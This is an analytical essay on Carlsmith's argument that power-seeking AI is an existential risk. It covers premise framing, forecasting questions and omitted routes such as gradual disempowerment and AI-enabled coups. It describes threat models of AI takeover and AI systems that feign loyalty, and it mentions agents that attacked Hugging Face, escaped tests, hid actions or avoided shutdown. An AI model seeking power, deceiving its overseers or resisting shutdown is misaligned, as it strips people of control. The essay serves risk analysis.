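In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares objects that Carlsmith's argument requires several things to happen for there to be a catastrophe but only one for humanity to be safe. He thinks survival may instead require several things to go right. Carlsmith's positively worded version doesn't answer this objection, because the failure of any one premise is still enough to avoid catastrophe.

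As an illustration, Soares lists three conditions for surviving to 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain might give these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which multiply to a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Soares says these aren't his own numbers.

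Carlsmith replied that the result depends mostly on whether survival really requires all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a less competent research community might solve an easy problem. In the example, at least one condition fails in 77.5 percent of cases. If humanity always survives when all three are met, Carlsmith's total of a 5.1 percent chance of catastrophe implies that it also survives about 93 percent of the time when at least one fails. Readers who find that rate absurdly high should reject his total, and those who find it reasonable should reject the claim that survival requires all three conditions.

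Carlsmith also argued that some outcomes do require many things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought the argument about AI had at least two separate parts, that AI arrives and that everyone dies as a result, and that three parts was close to the minimum. If an underlying cause links the premises, he would make that cause a separate premise. His candidates included a very fast or concentrated jump in AI capabilities and general incompetence in society's response.

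Carlsmith's own credences don't fit the claim that survival needs many things to go right. About half of the survival probability in them, 48 of 95 percentage points, comes from worlds where nobody has to solve alignment, because APS systems aren't feasible or people have little reason to build them. Soares's three answers leave only 23 percentage points for survival, and 15 of those come from APS systems not becoming feasible by 2070. So even on his pessimistic numbers, most of the chance of survival depends on one condition, at least until 2070.

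A reader in 2026 who considers Timelines and Incentives settled as true can no longer count the chance that either is false towards avoiding catastrophe. With Carlsmith's other credences unchanged, the probability of avoiding catastrophe is still 90 percent, and two-thirds of that comes from the chance that alignment is manageable or misaligned systems are too unattractive to deploy.

Lifland made a related objection in his review of Carlsmith's report. He wrote that players of strategy board games often aim for "win conditions", positions from which they are confident of winning. He wanted to ask how likely humanity is to reach a comparable position, in which nobody will deploy AI systems that disempower people. One possible intermediate position would be an agreement among the major developers to slow down, with safe AI systems helping to prevent anyone from building dangerous ones. Lifland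 suspected that Carlsmith's wording leads readers to imagine one AI system or group of systems and ask whether it would take over, so they may overlook how many developers have to behave safely.

Carlsmith agreed that his report could have emphasized the need for such a position. But he thought a question about reaching a good future would be too broad, because it would also cover human misuse of aligned AI, disasters unrelated to AI and merely mediocre futures. Lifland accepted that risks unrelated to AI were outside the report's scope, but still thought it important to work out which situations would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

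A catastrophe can require many failures and still need only one bad occasion. Suppose four layers of defense each fail half of the time, independently of one another. On any one occasion, such as the release of a new system, all four fail with a probability of 6.25 percent. But if there are ten such occasions, and they are also independent, the chance that all four layers fail on at least one of them is:

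1 − (1 − 0.0625)¹⁰ ≈ 48 percent

Catastrophe occurs if every layer fails on any one of the ten occasions. If the same hidden weakness decided the result on every occasion, the risk would stay at 6.25 percent however many occasions there were. Carlsmith's premises cover the whole period to 2070, so his credences should already allow for repeated chances of failure, but Lifland worries that many people's credences don't allow for them.

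### Why the framing changes people's answers

The probabilities of survival and catastrophe add up to 100 percent, so a consistent person gets the same probability of catastrophe from either framing if both describe the same outcomes. People who are unsure, or who distrust speculative claims, can get very different probabilities from the two framings. Carlsmith wrote his positive version partly because some readers may consider skepticism more virtuous and so give a low probability to whatever claim they are reading.

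The table shows the probability of catastrophe for someone who gives every claim 50 percent and for a skeptic who gives every claim 30 percent. The last row assumes that humanity survives only if all three of Soares's conditions are met.

| What each claim describes | Number of claims | Catastrophe if every answer is 50% | Catastrophe if every answer is 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A condition for catastrophe, as in Carlsmith's longer version | 6 | 1.6% | 0.07% |
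| A condition for catastrophe, as in his shorter version | 3 | 12.5% | 2.7% |
| A layer of safety that holds | 4 | 6.3% | 24% |
| A step in the economic formula | 4 | 19% | 4.6% |
| A condition for survival | 3 | 87.5% | 97% |

The skeptic's two rows use the same kind of multiplication. Their results differ mainly because doubting conditions for catastrophe lowers the risk, while doubting layers of safety raises it.

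Cappelen and colleagues see this as an advantage of their approach, because it makes critics of AI risk explain how humanity would survive instead of just finding fault with stories of destruction. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), says the approach starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for what might save it. Most debates start by assuming survival. Neither starting point is evidence about AI, so a reader has reason to distrust an answer that depends on which one they chose.

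Answering 50 percent to each of six claims gives an overall probability of about 1.6 percent, and doing the same for three claims gives 12.5 percent. Soares notes that Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between these results and is close to their geometric mean of 4.4 percent. He worries that Carlsmith's number mostly reflects a habit of answering about 50 percent to each claim, but Carlsmith's totals for the two versions of the argument are nearly equal, which is evidence against that.

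### Describing a system too broadly

A further objection concerns how broadly an argument describes AI systems. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *The Problem*, its case that advanced AI threatens humanity. *MIRI’s “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution* argues that this case relies on replacing a specific description with a vaguer one.

The critic's first example is a guess at how many children a new acquaintance has. The answer is a whole number that a computer could store in 32 bits, and more than 99.9 percent of such numbers are over a million. Concluding that the acquaintance probably has over a million children would be absurd, because it ignores the fact that the number counts children. More generally, someone who knows X, and knows that X implies a broader description Y, should estimate the probability of an outcome A using P(A | X). "Diagnostic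 dilution" is the mistake of using P(A | Y) instead.

The critic then applies this to an imaginary AI that builds football stadiums. It would negotiate with planners and deal with unreliable suppliers, so it would show goal-directed behavior. Systems that pursue goals often try to eliminate agents that threaten them, so the stadium builder probably would too. The critic admits that this is a caricature of the institute's argument, but objects that building a stadium doesn't require eliminating anyone. The conclusion follows only if readers forget that the system was supposed to build stadiums.

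A commenter replied that forgetting X matters only if X is unusual among the cases that Y covers. The commenter derived a limit, in which "not A" means that the dangerous outcome doesn't happen:

P(X | Y) ≤ P(not A | Y) / P(not A | X)

If 99 percent of goal-directed systems would eliminate threats, but only 20 percent of systems that carry out long, complex projects would, then the systems that carry out such projects can make up at most 1.25 percent of all goal-directed systems (0.01 / 0.80). The commenter thought this implausible, because systems that carry out long projects are the standard example of systems with goals. The critic answered that any particular set of useful behaviors is a tiny fraction of what all imaginable goal-directed agents might do, so the share could easily be that small.

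They seem to refer to different populations. If Y covers every imaginable agent, useful systems could easily be rare. If it covers only the agents that developers are likely to build, useful systems probably make up a large share of it, and little dilution is possible. But then supporting the 99 percent requires evidence about how developers train AI, rather than a claim about imaginable agents.

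Other commenters pointed out that the example omits the institute's claim that developers are bad at giving AI systems the goals they intend. One also thought that building a stadium was too easy a task because it has an end, and that an AI told to maximize a stadium's income forever would have much more use for power. The critic accepted that further technical arguments might still support the conclusion, such as the argument that capable systems tend to acquire the general features of goal-directed agents, but found the evidence for this weak.

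Bales and colleagues make a similar point without using the term. They write that what matters is whether power would help with the goals that future AI systems have, which may not be typical of goals in general. In his 2024 essay, Carlsmith credits Garfinkel with a comparison to cars. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to expect that a car from a factory won't run.

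Dilution can also make AI look safer than it is. Advanced AI systems are a kind of commercial software, and hardly any commercial software has ever tried to escape from its developer. A reader who estimated the risk from that broader description would ignore everything specific to systems that plan. Moving the boundary between premises doesn't change a consistent person's total, but dilution can change it in either direction because it discards information the person already has.

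### Different authors also hold different beliefs

Different people wrote these versions, so the totals alone can't show how much the structure of an argument matters. Soares and Carlsmith both gave probabilities for the same three-stage version, and Soares's total is 17 times as high. Most of that difference must come from their beliefs or from how they understood the terms. Each man's total changed far less when he switched to six premises, though both knew their earlier answers. The people in *AI Survival Stories* who give every layer 10 or 50 percent are invented, so their totals aren't anyone's forecast.

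Levinstein gave credences for Carlsmith's premises and also wrote about the Ur-argument, which allows another comparison. He and Rushing jointly estimate a 25 percent chance that an advanced AI system will pursue power in a way that poses an existential threat. Assuming Timelines and Incentives, Levinstein's credences in Carlsmith's premises give a 52 percent chance that misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage and a 26 percent chance that they disempower humanity. If a system poses an existential threat only when it would succeed in disempowering humanity, the estimates for the two versions almost match. If a serious but unsuccessful attempt also counts, the 25 percent is about half the 52 percent that his other answers suggest. Rushing's views may account for some of that gap.

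## Catastrophes that the premises leave out

Carlsmith describes the product of his six credences as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 even if one of the premises were false. He gives three examples:

- People might unintentionally deploy misaligned APS systems that don't even look attractive to deploy. Alignment Difficulty could then be false.
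- Somebody might build and deploy such systems without strong incentives, perhaps out of scientific curiosity. Incentives would be false.
- Systems that don't qualify as APS might seek power. This could happen even if Timelines were false.

A reader of the report raised another case, in which a reckless teenager builds a misaligned system in a basement. If ordinary precautions were enough to align AI, Alignment Difficulty would be false, but the teenager might not take them.

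The total probability of catastrophe has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe and all six premises true) + P(catastrophe and at least one premise false)

The probabilities Carlsmith assigns to his premises multiply to 5.1 percent. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes in which at least one premise is false, bringing his total to between 6 and 7 percent. His credences put the chance that at least one premise is false at 94.9 percent, so the extra point or two implies a 1 to 2 percent chance of catastrophe in those futures. That fits his remark that he would feel a lot less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that a premise was false.

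The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is a lower bound only on the risk he himself should estimate. If his 40 percent for Disempowerment is far too high, the real risk could be below 5 percent.

Carlsmith deliberately excludes two other kinds of catastrophe, and the percentage point or two he adds to his estimate doesn't cover them. In one, AI gives power to the wrong people. In the other, misaligned systems cause a catastrophe without seeking power, like an electrical grid failure that leaves a town dark, but on a vastly larger scale.

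Two of his reviewers also gave totals higher than the product of their credences. The last column below shows the probability of a catastrophe if at least one premise is false, as implied by each person's numbers.

| Person | All six premises true | Broader total | What the broader total covers | Catastrophe if a premise is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith | 5% | 6–7% | Power-seeking AI | 1–2% |
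| Lifland | 30% | 35–40% | Any existential catastrophe involving AI | 7–14% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% | Possibly any existential catastrophe involving AI | 38% |

Lifland's premises cover between three-quarters and six-sevenths of the risk he sees. He is much more worried than Carlsmith about futures in which a premise is false, partly because he counts a wider range of catastrophes. Neither reviewer divided the extra risk among particular routes to catastrophe.

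### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a route to catastrophe that needs no coordinated power-seeking by AI. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't function without human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to workers. If AI did the work, people would lose most of their wages and therefore much of their influence as consumers.

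Competition would drive the change. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to companies that let AI make decisions faster. Governments that depended on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to keep citizens productive or listen to them, as already happens in some countries that depend on oil revenue. A government with automated police and soldiers also wouldn't have to worry about them refusing orders.

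Governments could protect people's living standards by taxing AI companies and sharing the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would lose political leverage. They would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two results. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich, but almost all economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people can't meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues consider both an enormous loss of human potential, but a reader who had only relative disempowerment in mind might give Carlsmith's Catastrophe premise a probability much lower than 95 percent.

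All of this could happen while every AI system does what its owner asks, in which case Alignment Difficulty could be false. Even if alignment were hard, High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment would be false unless misaligned power-seeking also caused the damage. Both premises would include this route only if they counted influence that AI systems gain without seeking it.

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for how well any system, including an economy or a government, satisfies what people want. A reader who used that meaning in Carlsmith's argument might assign a high probability to Alignment Difficulty while expecting every AI system to be obedient. But High-Impact Failures would still refer to power-seeking by misaligned AI, so the reader's premises would no longer describe the same scenario.

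### Collapse after many smaller disruptions

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, which are abrupt and caused by extremely powerful AI, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse it can't recover from.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalized propaganda make public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design more dangerous pathogens. Surveillance spreads in democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to manage, so a shock that a healthy society could survive might destroy this one.

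Kasirzadeh classifies Carlsmith's report as an account of decisive risk, but the report's premises would also cover a series of small power grabs over twenty years. They exclude most of the 2040 scenario because people cause much of the harm and some of it doesn't require APS systems.

The outcome also differs, because AI systems may hold no more power than people do after a collapse. Replacing "misaligned power-seeking" with "any use of AI" would cover the causes of a collapse but not the collapse itself, so the Disempowerment premise would also have to include an unrecoverable collapse.

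Someone would then have to decide how much of a collapse to attribute to AI, since a war or pandemic unrelated to AI could trigger it. If such a shock had a 1 percent chance of ending civilization without AI and a 3 percent chance after years of AI disruptions, AI would add 2 percentage points of risk. But forecasters estimating only whether a collapse would follow AI disruptions would count all 3.

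*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk into one category, which it describes as unintentional, with no single AI system causing a defining event. However, Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis needs a trigger, while people could lose their influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe without any crisis.

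Another paper, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), criticizes both accounts and argues that both assume uninterrupted technological progress. Estimating the probability of these routes would therefore require a premise about continued progress, and some of the doubts that lower the probability of Carlsmith's Timelines premise would apply to it too.

### Coups and other misuse

The research organization Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a few people, or even one, could use AI to seize a country. Its authors, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, identify three dangers:

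- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Even dictators currently need people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse.
- A company's chief executive could order AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation could pass the loyalty on, until secretly loyal systems reached the military.
- A few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan, design weapons or hack into military robots.

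Forethought argues that the leaders of a coup in the leading AI country could eventually gain control of the rest of the world and use AI to stay in power indefinitely. Nearly all of humanity would then be permanently disempowered, but by other people. If the AI systems did what the coup's leaders wanted, the coup wouldn't involve misaligned power-seeking, so it wouldn't make High-Impact Failures true. To include such a coup, the premise would have to count power that people seize by using AI.

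Secret loyalty is harder to classify. Carlsmith defines misaligned power-seeking by what a system's designers intended, so whether the system is misaligned depends on whose intentions count. The executive intended the coup, but the engineers thought they were building an ordinary military system.

Coups are only one form of misuse. *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024), from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, also includes AI-enabled weapons and reckless deployment. The full report separates misuse from "accident risks" such as takeover by misaligned AI. Reckless deployment could lead to either. If a company carelessly releases an obedient system and terrorists use it to make a pathogen, the result is misuse. Carlsmith's premises may cover the case if the system is instead misaligned and takes over.

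### Power that people give away

Carlsmith's premises cover some of the voluntary transfers of power that concerned Levinstein, because Carlsmith lists payment, promises and persuasion among the ways a misaligned system could gain power. If an AI manipulated voters into putting it in charge, that would count as power-seeking, even if the voters were happy with their choice.

People might hand over one decision after another because the AI's decisions were better, then find that they couldn't take that power back. If no system had sought the power, High-Impact Failures would be false. The argument could cover this case by counting any transfer of power that people would reject on reflection. High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment would then depend partly on what people would want if they understood the consequences, which is harder to observe than damage.

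Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI systems may ultimately be right, especially if they are conscious and cooperative, but he wants people to choose this knowingly. A reader who agreed would exclude well-informed transfers of power from the argument, however much people gave away.

The table brings together where each route leaves Carlsmith's argument and what change would include it.

| Route | Premises that can be false | Change that would include it |
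| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual disempowerment | Alignment Difficulty, High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment | Count influence that AI systems gain without seeking it |
| Accumulative risk | Any of the first five | Count harm from any use of AI, and add collapse to Disempowerment |
| AI-enabled coups | Alignment Difficulty, High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment | Count power that people seize by using AI |
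| Voluntary handover | Alignment Difficulty, High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment | Count transfers that people would reject on reflection |

### A wider question gets a higher answer

Each of these changes makes the argument cover more catastrophes, so the total probability should rise even if nobody becomes more worried. In the example below, the product of the premise probabilities is Carlsmith's, and all the other figures are invented.

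| Question | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Will all six premises be true? | 5.1% |
| Will power-seeking AI cause an existential catastrophe, whether or not all six are true? | 6.6% |
| Will that happen, or will people gradually lose their influence to AI? | 8.6% |
| Will either of those happen, or will a small group permanently seize power with AI? | 10.1% |

The same person could give all four answers at once. If they published the first in one year and the last in another, readers might think their estimate of the risk had doubled.

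A small part of Carlsmith's revision from 5 to more than 10 percent may come from counting more kinds of catastrophe. The 5 percent figure covers only scenarios in which all six premises are true, while one of his notes describes the later one as his overall probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. If he meant that literally, the comparable figure from 2021 would be 6 to 7 percent, which would still leave most of the increase. He may, however, have meant the same thing both times.

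People may also give too little probability to catastrophes that the premises leave out, since even experienced mechanics underestimated the causes missing from a pruned fault tree. Carlsmith calls the percentage point or two he adds for these other routes "especially unprincipled", so it is a weak basis for treating them as unimportant.

### Routes that affect one another

The probabilities of the separate routes can be added only if no catastrophe counts under two of them. Forethought points out that coup leaders might unknowingly use AI systems that only pretend to be loyal and could later take power for themselves. This could also make all six of Carlsmith's premises true. If a person gave the six premises together 5 percent and AI-enabled coups 4 percent, with 1 percentage point counted in both, the total would be 8 percent.

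Anonymous 2 objected that Carlsmith's framing neglects the correlation between catastrophes from misuse and catastrophes from misalignment. Carlsmith can exclude misuse from the outcome he is estimating, but he still has to consider it when he assigns probabilities to the premises, because misuse can change how likely they are.

Misuse of AI could make the premises more likely. A coup leader would have to trust AI systems with weapons and couldn't easily ask other people to oversee those systems, since most people would oppose the coup. But misuse could also make the premises less likely. Anonymous 2 suggested that it might provide the warning shots that prompt society to correct its mistakes. For example, a terrorist attack using an obedient AI could lead to strict rules that also stop a misaligned one.

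One catastrophe can also prevent another. If a dictator seized the world in 2045 and banned all further AI development, a takeover by misaligned AI might become very unlikely. The premise High-Impact Failures or the premise Disempowerment could then be false. This future would count toward the 95 percent chance of avoiding Carlsmith's catastrophe, so that figure is not the chance that AI turns out well.

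Anonymous 2's objection is sound, but it doesn't show whether Carlsmith's 5 percent is too high or too low. The reviewer's own total was under 0.001 percent, so the correlation evidently didn't lead them to expect much risk from misaligned AI.

### Why keep the argument narrow?

A narrow argument is easier to test. Garfinkel could direct his objections at Alignment Difficulty, and Aschenbrenner could direct many of his at Disempowerment. If either had persuaded Carlsmith that the premise was false, Carlsmith's estimate would have fallen to the extra percentage point or two he added for scenarios outside the premises. The same objections would do little to refute the claim that AI will somehow cause a catastrophe, because anyone defending it could cite coups or social collapse instead.

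But Carlsmith also doubts his argument more generally, because it feels like "a very specific way things could go". He suspects that visions of the future like this one are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them considered. This doubt is a reason to lower the probability that all six premises are true, but a weaker reason to expect safety, since the future could depart from the premises and still end in one of the other catastrophes.

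The narrow total can also mislead policymakers. Forethought advises governments not to merge AI development into a single project unless reducing other risks requires it. A merger could end a race between companies, making the release of misaligned systems less likely, but it would also put the most powerful AI under fewer people's control. If the merger cut the risk covered by the six premises from 5 to 3 percent and raised the separate risk of a permanent coup from 2 to 5 percent, the combined risk would rise from 7 to 8 percent. A government that looked only at Carlsmith's premises would think the merger had made people safer.

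## Turning the premises into questions that can be settled

A narrow argument is easier to test only if people can agree on whether its premises came true. By Carlsmith's account, his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market, where someone has to decide which bets won, and more precise versions might cover fewer scenarios.

### What a question needs

A forecast can only be settled as right or wrong if its question has an observable event, a source of information about it, a judge, a deadline and rules for unclear cases. High-Impact Failures has an event and a deadline, although it is unclear whether "by 2070" includes 2070 itself. It has no source, judge or rules.

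Forecasters call turning a vague claim into a question that can be settled "operationalization". *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team of writers did this for 75 questions about AI risk. The writers drafted several versions of each question and compared how much of the original idea each version captured, how easily a judge could settle it, and how much effort forecasters would need to answer it. They also looked for false positives, where the answer would be yes although the intended event hadn't happened, and false negatives, where the answer would be no although it had.

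In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. The result was something like a false negative, since anyone who had predicted that a government would soon step in was arguably right.

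Some questions need human judgment to settle, however carefully they are worded. *Long list of AI questions* leaves such cases to a "resolution council". Forecasters then have to predict what the council will decide. The mistake in *Introducing LEAP* shows how easily people confuse such a prediction with the probability of the event itself.

### A question for High-Impact Failures

Here is one possible draft:

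> Before January 1, 2071, will AI systems that their developers have released to outside users cause at least $1 trillion (in 2021 dollars) in total direct damage by gaining access, money or influence that neither the developer nor the user authorized? An incident counts only if a government investigation finds that the system was pursuing a goal rather than making a mistake, and a government or insurer has estimated the damage. Both the finding and the estimate must be published before 2073.

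The draft leaves out Carlsmith's first three premises because it is hard to see how a judge could rule on Alignment Difficulty. The answer is therefore comparable to Carlsmith's 14 percent for the first four premises together, not to his 65 percent for High-Impact Failures alone. If the question captures the premise perfectly, the answer should be slightly higher than his, since released systems might do this much damage even if an earlier premise were false.

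The word "released" excludes agents that escape from tests, including most of those that attacked Hugging Face. The word "direct" excludes falls in share prices. A commenter on *Probability of AI-caused disaster* pointed out that technology companies lost about $1 trillion in market value when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek became popular, and asked whether this counted. If such losses counted, a successful product could make High-Impact Failures true without any AI system misbehaving.

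The draft adds up damage from many incidents, as Carlsmith does. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts only a single event, so a thousand separate $900 million failures would still resolve it to no. The Manifold question also values each death at $10 million, while the draft counts deaths only if the official estimate does.

Establishing the cause is harder than measuring the damage. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* suggests asking who is legally or morally at fault. If an AI designs a bridge that nobody reviews and the bridge collapses, the deaths count toward that question. They would not meet Carlsmith's premise, which requires a problem with the system's objectives rather than an engineering error. To tell the two apart, investigators would need detailed records of what the system did and, ideally,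 how it reasoned. METR had such records for the attack on Hugging Face, but many future incidents will leave less evidence, especially if the system tries to hide its actions.

A second drafter could reasonably be less strict. Their version might include unreleased systems, count each death as $10 million of damage, and, if there has been no official investigation, let a panel decide whether unauthorized power-seeking was the most likely cause. The table shows how a forecaster who agrees with Carlsmith might answer the two drafts. All the figures except the 14 percent are invented.

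| | Strict draft | Broad draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Futures where the first four premises are true and the answer is yes | 8 of 14 points | 13 of 14 points |
| Power-seeking does the damage, but an earlier premise is false | 1 point | 2 points |
| The judge counts errors or human misuse as power-seeking | 1 point | 7 points |
| Answer to the question | 10% | 22% |

The forecaster has one view of the future, yet one answer is more than twice the other.

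### Forecasts of AI disasters

The existing question closest to High-Impact Failures is one on Manifold about whether an AI-related disaster will kill a million people or cause $1 trillion of damage before 2070. It has the same damage threshold and almost the same deadline. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, Manifold users gave a 44 percent chance, about three times Carlsmith's 14 percent. But "AI-related" could include accidents and human misuse, so the two figures may be consistent.

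The other questions in the table differ in their deadlines, thresholds and rules about causes. The Metaculus figures come from Metaculus in October 2025.

| Forecasters | Deadline | Harm | Cause | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus users | Before 2032 | 100 deaths or $1 billion | AI malfunction | 80% |
| Metaculus users | Before 2032 | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | AI malfunction | 40% |
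| Manifold users | Before 2030 | A million deaths or $100 billion | AI decisions or misuse | 32% |
| Manifold users | Before 2070 | A million deaths or $1 trillion | AI-related disaster | 44% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | By the end of 2050 | 50 deaths or $100 billion | AI-driven event | 62% |

Carlsmith and the two Metaculus questions all exclude disasters that people order an AI to cause. The Metaculus questions also exclude disasters caused by human negligence, such as failing to monitor a system properly. The negligence exclusion could rule out most of what Carlsmith has in mind, because power-seeking that does a trillion dollars of damage would almost certainly involve some failure of monitoring. OpenAI missed several warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, so a strict judge might exclude even a much larger version of that attack.

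The institute's question has the opposite problem. Only part of the 62 percent is for misaligned power-seeking, and the forecasters didn't give a separate figure for it. They most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and some expected people to use AI as a weapon. The superforecasters' median was 70 percent, higher than the experts', although superforecasters are usually the more skeptical group.

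As with California's law, many events would meet the institute's threshold through deaths long before they cost $100 billion. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also uses $100 billion, but pairs it with a million deaths, so an accident that killed 60 people would meet the institute's definition but not MIT's. MIT also counts civilization-scale harms that have no price, such as the collapse of democratic norms, and these make a judge's work much harder. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that experts gave 18 of the study's 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

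Clear wording doesn't guarantee a reliable forecast, particularly when few people answer. In Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, the probability for the 1,000-death question was 25 percent with 36 forecasters and later rose to 40 percent. At one point, Manifold users gave AI a 56 percent chance of killing at least 10,000 people in a disaster before 2029 but a 55 percent chance of killing at least 1,000, even though any disaster that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one.

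Forecasts about larger catastrophes are even less stable. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* defines a global catastrophe as the death of at least 10 percent of humanity within five years, and gives a 25 percent chance that, if one occurs, an AI failure will be the cause. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* had recorded 40 percent for the same question and multiplied it by a 33 percent chance of such a catastrophe this century, for a total of 13 percent. With the newer figure, the total would be 8 percent. Tamay's 2019 follow-up question in the series is whether an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95 percent of people. The forecast was 68 percent with 226 respondents and 45 percent with 241.

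In 2022 Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, took the simpler approach of asking about the outcome directly. Eleven members gave a combined 25 percent chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, provided no other catastrophe came before APS systems. Individual answers ranged from 3 to 91.5 percent, although most of the forecasters had at least read Carlsmith's report. Five members who hadn't been highly involved in effective altruism, a movement where concern about AI is common, gave a combined 14 percent. The question didn't define a takeover, so some of the range could reflect different definitions.

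The group also gave a 38 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070. Good Judgment's panel of superforecasters gave 6 percent on a similar question that covered only loss of control. Both groups are made up of people with good records, so asking such people a single question about the total risk isn't enough to produce agreement.

Even one person's answer can be unstable. Samotsvety (2024) later put the chance of an AI calamity at 9.7 percent, based on six answers between 1 and 40 percent. One forecaster wrote that they went back and forth between 0.2 and 20 percent, a hundredfold range for one question. The two drafts for High-Impact Failures differed only by a factor of 2.2.

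### Looking for questions that change minds

A question that doesn't match a premise can still be useful if its answer would change how worried people are. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and asked each which events would greatly change their probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100. The interviews produced "conditional trees", diagrams that show how much each event would raise or lower that probability.

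Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their forecast of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to calculate the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that learning whether the event happened would remove on average. An event that would greatly change the forecast but almost certainly won't happen scores low.

| Question | Share of uncertainty removed |
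| --- | --- |
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffective response? | 6.3% |
| Will AI systems deprive many people of money, votes, movement, internet access, housing or jobs? | 3.6% |
| Will revenue from deep learning reach a set level? | 1.7% |
| Will developers have to disable an AI after it seeks power? | 1.6% |
| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting platforms | 0.3% |

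Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones. But the figures come from only eight people, who made very quick judgments about unlikely events.

The second question is more precise than Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise. For example, the answer is yes if AI systems in one country prevent at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. But that would be a small and possibly reversible loss of power, and a badly designed government computer system could cause it. The fourth question is closer to High-Impact Failures and has a cost threshold of $5 million. OpenAI's shutdown of its research models after the attack on Hugging Face might already qualify, depending on how a judge calculated the cost.

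The writers also adjusted thresholds so that the answers wouldn't be almost certain in advance. This makes a question more informative but can move it further from the original idea. For example, if a billion-dollar failure seems inevitable and a ten-trillion-dollar one seems nearly impossible, a writer who wants an informative question might choose a threshold between them, even if nothing in the premise or about AI singles it out.

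The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring its concerned and skeptical participants closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous abilities in AI systems, such as the ability to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The skeptics wanted real-world demonstrations, so such a finding would worry them, while the concerned group would be reassured if nothing was found. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between them, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for a typical pair.

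The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned participants' best questions were about alignment, while the skeptics' were about lethal technology and harmful power-seeking. The institute points out that if a single question could remove most of a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already. Precise versions of Carlsmith's premises might therefore show exactly where people disagree without bringing them much closer together.

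### Premises that are hard to settle

Some premises are much easier than others to replace with a proxy, an observable event that stands in for the premise.

| Premise | Possible proxy | Main difference from the premise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | A system passes a set of capability tests | Existing AGI definitions don't match APS systems |
| Incentives | Companies spend a set amount each year on AI agents | Spending may go to other designs |
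| Alignment Difficulty | No AGI passes alignment tests by 2070 | The answer is also yes if there is no AGI |
| High-Impact Failures | AI causes $1 trillion of damage | The cause may be error or misuse |
| Disempowerment | Fewer than 5,000 people remain | People could survive without power |
| Catastrophe | None | The answer depends on values |

Timelines and Incentives have good proxies because tests and company accounts can settle most of each question. For High-Impact Failures, a judge can measure the damage but may be unable to establish the motive.

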